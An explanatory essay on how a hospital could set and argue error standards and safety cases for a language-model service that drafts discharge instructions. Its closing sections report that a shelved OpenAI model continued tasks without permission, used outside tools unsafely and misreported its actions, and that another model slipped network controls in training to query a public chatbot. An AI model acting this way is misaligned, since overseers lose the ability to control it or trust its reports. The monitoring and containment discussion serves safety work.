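Aviation's method of setting a target could work for a narrow use of a language model. Suppose, with invented figures, that hospitals found a serious error in one of every 2,000 sets of discharge instructions written by doctors. A regulator could require that instructions drafted by a language model have no higher error rate after a clinician reviews them. If the regulator identified five kinds of serious error and divided the limit equally among them, each could occur no more than once in 10,000 sets. The regulator could tighten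 the limits as drafting services improved.

To do this, the regulator would need good records of how often doctors' instructions go wrong, and few hospitals have them. It would also need reports of failures from hospitals already using such services. Here too, Princeton University recommends learning from aviation, where pilots and others can report incidents through a confidential national system. Hospitals could begin collecting both kinds of record now, before anyone solves the technical problems of testing language models.

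## Under what conditions would a sensitive deployment be acceptable?

If the hospital bases the pass mark on doctors' own errors, it assumes that a drafting service is acceptable as long as it does no worse than they do. Other people would require a fixed limit on failures, every affordable precaution, or a person to make certain decisions however accurate the machine is. The same service can pass one of these standards and fail another, so the hospital should choose its standard before it sees any test results.

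### A fixed limit

Everyone knows in advance that the hospital's limit is one serious failure in 10,000 drafts, so a supplier whose service misses it can't argue afterwards that the result was good enough, and neither can a manager who wants the savings. A fixed limit also protects patients in hospitals where present practice is poor.

But the number means little without a comparison to the alternative, which is instructions written by doctors, who make mistakes too. Allowing about 36 serious failures a year would be shocking if the doctors' instructions had none.

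Wong and colleagues (2008) checked the discharge prescriptions of 150 patients at a Toronto hospital and found unintended discrepancies, such as an omitted drug, for 41% of the patients. They judged that 31 of the discrepancies, or about one for every five patients, could cause discomfort or worsen the patient's condition. Most of these probably wouldn't have put anyone back in hospital. But if even one in 100 was that serious, doctors made a serious error for about one patient in 500, or 20 times as often as the hospital would allow. The doctors would have met the hospital's limit only if fewer than about one in 2,000 of these discrepancies were that serious.

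Kripalani and colleagues (2012) followed 851 heart patients for 30 days after discharge. Half of the patients had at least one clinically important medication error, and about a quarter of the errors were serious or life-threatening. The count included patients who didn't take their medicines as directed, so not all of these errors came from the written instructions.

Both studies are old, and neither used the hospital's definition of a serious failure, so one in 500 is only a rough guess. The hospital could measure its own rate by having pharmacists check 5,000 sets of doctors' instructions, for $100,000. If they found ten serious errors, the estimate would be one in 500, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 1,040 to one in 270. The pharmacists should check the service's drafts in the same batch without knowing who or what wrote each one, so they apply the same standard to both.

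A fixed limit is therefore easier to defend if it comes from a measured rate. To show that the service's rate of serious errors is below even the lowest plausible rate for doctors, the hospital would need about 3,100 drafts without one, roughly a tenth of the number the original limit requires. One in 10,000 could remain the hospital's long-term goal.

### No worse than present practice

The case for comparing the service with doctors is that patients will get instructions from somebody either way. Suppose doctors make a serious error for one patient in 500 and the service, with a clinician checking its drafts, makes one for every 2,500. With 1,000 patients a day, doctors would make two serious errors a day, and the service would make two every five days. If the hospital spent ten weeks testing the service before using it, patients would suffer about 112 serious errors that the service would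 have avoided. These patients are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them, whereas a patient harmed by the service may be reported in the newspapers.

This calculation assumes that the service is better, which is what the hospital is trying to find out. If the service actually made five serious errors a day, waiting ten weeks would prevent 210. The possible harm from waiting is a good reason to test quickly and to let a small number of patients benefit under close supervision while testing continues, but not to skip the test.

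An average can also hide that some patients are worse off. Suppose the service makes a serious error for one patient in 1,000 overall, half as often as doctors do. Serious errors would fall from 730 a year to 365. But suppose also that 5% of patients speak little English and need translated instructions, and that the service makes a serious error for one in 100 of them. Serious errors in that group would rise from about 37 a year to about 183.

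Those patients would bear most of the new risk and receive little of the benefit. The hospital would save doctors' time, worth about $3.65 million a year at the earlier figure of $10 per draft, and the supplier would earn its fees. One remedy is to apply the comparison to each group of patients as well as to the average. In this example, doctors could keep writing the instructions for patients who speak little English. The hospital could also spend part of its savings on checking drafts and on compensating harmed patients without making them prove negligence.

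Equal error rates can have different consequences, because software can repeat one mistake quickly. A service that worked perfectly for 27 years and then omitted a drug from every draft for one day would have the same average failure rate as one that made a serious error every ten days. Doctors rarely all make the same mistake on the same day. A service that replaces them therefore needs a limit on how many patients a single fault can affect, as well as on its average failure rate.

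### As safe as is reasonably practicable

Both of these standards let a supplier stop improving once its service passes, but British safety law requires more. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing wall, the Court of Appeal explained that a precaution is "reasonably practicable" unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

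In an invented example, a program that compares each draft with the current prescriptions costs $50,000 a year and prevents 20 serious errors. At $2,500 per error, the hospital would have to install it, even if the service already met its limit. Paying a second clinician to read every draft might prevent another 15 errors, but at $20 a draft it would cost $7.3 million a year, or nearly $490,000 per error. Whether that cost is grossly disproportionate depends on how badly the errors would harm people.

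The standard has two weaknesses. The organisation that would pay for a precaution usually makes the first estimate of its value, and it can conclude that everything it hasn't done is too expensive. A very dangerous system could also pass if nobody knew an affordable way to make it safer. Britain's Health and Safety Executive addresses the second problem by setting a level of risk above which it treats an activity as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Organisations must still take every reasonable precaution when the risk is below that level. Requiring the hospital to publish its calculation would help with the first problem, because outsiders could dispute the figures.

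The hospital could combine the three standards in the same way. The model's error rate would have to be no higher than the doctors' measured rate, both overall and for each group of patients. Even then, the hospital would have to take every reasonable precaution to lower it further.

### Decisions that people should keep

Some people object to letting a machine make certain decisions, however low its error rate. A judge who sends someone to prison owes that person reasons and a chance to reply, and must answer for the decision. A program that predicted the right sentence more often than judges do would offer none of this. On this view, being sentenced by the program would wrong a prisoner even if the sentence were correct.

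One reply is that an incorrect decision is also unfair to the person it affects. If officials refuse 3% of valid benefits claims and a model would refuse 1%, keeping the officials denies money to two more of every 100 people entitled to it. Officials don't always give their real reasons either. An official who approves whatever the model suggests adds little judgment to the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

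These objections show that putting a person at the end of the process isn't enough, but they don't remove the duty to give reasons. An office can often fulfil that duty without giving up the model's accuracy. It could let the model approve claims and send every proposed refusal to an official who has independent access to the facts and the time and authority to overrule the model. The official would have to state the facts and the rule behind each decision. This arrangement wouldn't suit a criminal court, where every verdict or sentence involves judgment about a person and the case against delegation is strongest.

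The hospital's service raises this problem only if it starts making medical decisions. A doctor has already chosen the medicines, and the service writes down that choice. If the record doesn't show whether a patient should keep taking atenolol with a new beta blocker, the service should leave the line blank and flag it for the doctor. A named clinician should also be responsible for each set of instructions, and the hospital should give that clinician enough time to check it.

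### How a safety case works

Once the hospital has chosen its standard, it needs to show that the service meets that standard. It can do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

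A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be proved false. "The service is safe" is too vague. The claim should specify the patients, the software version, the kind of failure and its highest acceptable rate. As Zhao points out, it should also specify how strong the evidence must be.

The next step is to argue for the claim by breaking it into smaller ones. For example, few seriously wrong instructions will reach patients if few drafts are seriously wrong and reviewers catch most of those that are. The author then supports each smaller claim with evidence, such as a test on past records or an experiment with planted errors. A reader who doubts the conclusion can trace it back to the evidence and see which assumption to challenge.

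Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments for advanced models and thinks a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. It would ideally end with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. A case for a service that drafts discharge instructions could be much shorter because the service does much less.

The best-known weakness of safety cases is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had been completed recently, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they had treated the safety case as paperwork.

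Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that asking people to show a system is safe encourages this mistake. She would rather have them look for ways it could be unsafe. The hospital could pay a separate team to write the opposite case, that the service will seriously harm someone within a year. *Safety Cases Explained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly says that reviewers need resources and incentives to think of strange failures, but adds that they will still miss some.

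### A safety case for the hospital

The table outlines a case for the drafting service. All the figures are illustrative.

| Part | What the case states | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most one in 10,000 sets of instructions reaches a patient with a serious error | A lower rate among doctors, or a group of patients who fare worse |
| Scope | Adults on general wards whose prescriptions are all in the electronic record, with one fixed version of the service | Staff using it for children or dialysis patients |
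| Raw drafts | At most one in 2,000 is seriously wrong | Test records that don't resemble current patients |
| Review | Clinicians catch at least 80% of serious errors | Planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones |
| Final check | A program compares the edited text with current prescriptions and blocks mismatches | A wrong prescription in the record |
| Fallback | Doctors can write every set of instructions themselves at an hour's notice | Too few doctors on duty |
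| Incidents | Staff, patients and pharmacies report errors, including those caught in time | Fear of blame |
| Withdrawal | Seven serious errors in 30 days, or two with the same cause, suspend the service | Errors that nobody reports |
| Updates | No new version goes live until the hospital has repeated the relevant tests | A supplier that changes the model without notice |

Together, the claims about drafts and reviewers support the main claim. Finding no serious failure in about 7,400 independent drafts would show with 97.5% confidence that at most one draft in 2,000 is seriously wrong. The earlier corrections for similar cases and missed errors raise the number of drafts needed to about 17,500. If reviewers then caught 90 of 100 planted errors, the hospital could be 97.5% confident that they catch at least 82%. Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the hospital can be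 at least 95% confident that both hold. Multiplying one in 2,000 by the 18% of errors that reviewers might miss gives about one in 11,000, just within the limit.

Relying on reviewers reduces the testing from 71,000 drafts to 17,500, but the case for the service then depends on how many errors they catch. If they caught only 33 of the 100 planted errors, about the rate in the experiment with doctors answering patients' messages, the result would be one in 2,600. The service would then miss the hospital's limit, even though it might still make far fewer serious errors than doctors. The hospital couldn't use it under the fixed limit, but under the combined standard it could do so while looking for a reasonable way to catch more errors.

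The multiplication doesn't include mistakes that reviewers introduce while editing, so the program should check the text after the clinician edits it as well as before. The program won't catch every misleading sentence, so pharmacists should also read a random sample of the final instructions.

If the service saves doctors five minutes per draft, suspending it creates about 83 hours of extra work a day. A hospital that has used the savings to employ fewer doctors may be unable to switch the service off, even if it has a clear rule for when to do so. To maintain a fallback, hospitals should keep enough staff available and have doctors write some instructions themselves every week to stay in practice.

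The withdrawal rule is partly statistical. If the error rate were at the limit, the hospital would expect three serious errors in 30 days, and it would see seven or more in only about 3% of 30-day periods. If the rate rose to four times the limit, it would see seven or more in 95% of them. But this assumes that somebody reports every error. If people report only a third of them, the hospital could lower the trigger to four reports and still keep false alarms rare, but it would miss a fourfold increase 43% of the time. The pharmacists' random sample would help the hospital estimate how many errors go unreported, but finding enough serious ones for a precise estimate would take years.

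Pan and colleagues warn that incident reports also need denominators. Seven errors in 30,000 drafts call for a different response from seven in 3,000, so the hospital must record how many drafts each ward uses. It should also record the errors that clinicians catch, because these show what the service does before anyone corrects it.

After an update, the hospital could reread only the drafts that changed, as described earlier. It should also repeat the experiment with planted errors, using the kinds of mistake the new version makes. A version that makes fewer but subtler errors could leave patients worse off if reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

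### Widening the service in stages

Patients can benefit before the hospital has collected all this evidence if it releases the service in stages. The hospital starts with a narrow use under close supervision, then extends the service to more patients or supervises it less as the evidence grows.

| Stage | Patients | Who checks | Evidence needed to begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Any in scope, but no draft reaches them | Pharmacists, for the test | 500 past cases with no serious failure |
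| Pilot | Two wards, patients taking fewer than ten medicines | A clinician and then a pharmacist, for every draft | 3,100 drafts with no serious failure |
| Wider use | All adults in scope | A clinician, the program and random sampling | The full safety case, including separate results for complex patients |
| No routine review | Patients with short, unchanged medication lists | The program and random sampling | At least 30,000 drafts of this kind with no serious failure |

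Reading every draft in the pilot both protects patients and produces evidence. But evidence from one stage doesn't automatically support the next. A good record with patients who take three medicines is little evidence of how the model will perform with patients who take twelve, and good results from a ward where two people check every draft don't show what will happen where only one does.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited use of a model built for long tasks by the company's own staff revealed new kinds of failure that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. A staged release like this still puts early users at risk. Employees of an AI company can understand and accept that risk more easily than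 patients on a pilot ward, so the hospital should tell patients about the pilot and let them decline.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. An inconsistent suggestion is mostly an annoyance if a person approves outputs before they take effect, but nothing stops an error when the output is the final action. They also suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to full use, but warn against treating good scores as sufficient.

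Having a reviewer justifies relaxing the requirement, but by less than one might think. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, the hospital can accept raw drafts that fail ten times as often as the limit for a service working alone. If they catch only a third, raw drafts can fail only 1.5 times as often as that limit, or about once in 6,700. The requirement should therefore depend on the share of errors reviewers catch, rather than on whether the organisation has appointed any.

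Autonomy also includes what a system can do. A service that can change prescriptions could harm a patient before anyone reads a draft. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's and restricting its permissions like an untrusted account's. The hospital could follow this advice by letting its service read prescriptions but not change them.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

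On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in three ways that Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer, relays in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It would continue a task without asking the user's permission, sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe, and wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. But it was better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping short. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*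 reports that Jain described the balance between persistence and restraint as difficult to get right.

The change could have raised the model's score on an ordinary benchmark, because a model that ignores an obstacle may finish more tasks. In a hospital, a false report of what an agent did could be even more damaging than an unauthorised action. Staff can undo a changed prescription if they know about it, but a false report may stop them from looking. Before giving any agent the power to act, the hospital should compare the agent's account with a log kept by separate software.

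The decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes forgo a release, though OpenAI also had commercial reasons. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. It also judged its product by its own standard, and Jain, as quoted, mentioned a bar but gave no failure rate. A hospital therefore can't infer from the cancellation that the models OpenAI does release meet the hospital's limit.

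A different model from the shelved one escaped its restrictions during training on 20 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The agent was meant to work offline, but it found a gap in the network controls and queried a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. A withdrawal rule is of limited use if nobody acts on the alarm. In two and a half hours, the hospital's service could write about 100 drafts, even if its work were spread evenly around the clock.

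### Safety cases for training

On 29 September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for making training safer. They cover reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful outputs, but not the use of the finished model. In its post, quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

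The technical measures aim to train models not to exploit flaws in their tasks, and to contain and monitor the models. OpenAI suggests keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions and having a live monitor that alerts a person and automatically pauses a run. It also wants to keep automatic graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide signs of misbehaviour. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve major runs, and staff would write down in advance how each run might go wrong.

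Mowshowitz welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on lists of known problems, and wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. His first doubt is reasonable, because a list of precautions becomes a safety case only when someone states how much risk would remain and argues from evidence that the precautions keep it that low.

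The written dissent would also help the hospital guard against confirmation bias. Before each stage, the hospital could ask a pharmacist, a ward doctor and a patient representative to write down how the service might fail, and require the person who approves the stage to answer their concerns.

By November, OpenAI said its new processes included safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. Early in training, when the company is less certain how a model will behave, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. The model's behaviour matters more once it has wider access.

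OpenAI has also let outsiders examine some of the evidence. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements on 16 November with four independent assessors, who will look at how models behave in training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.
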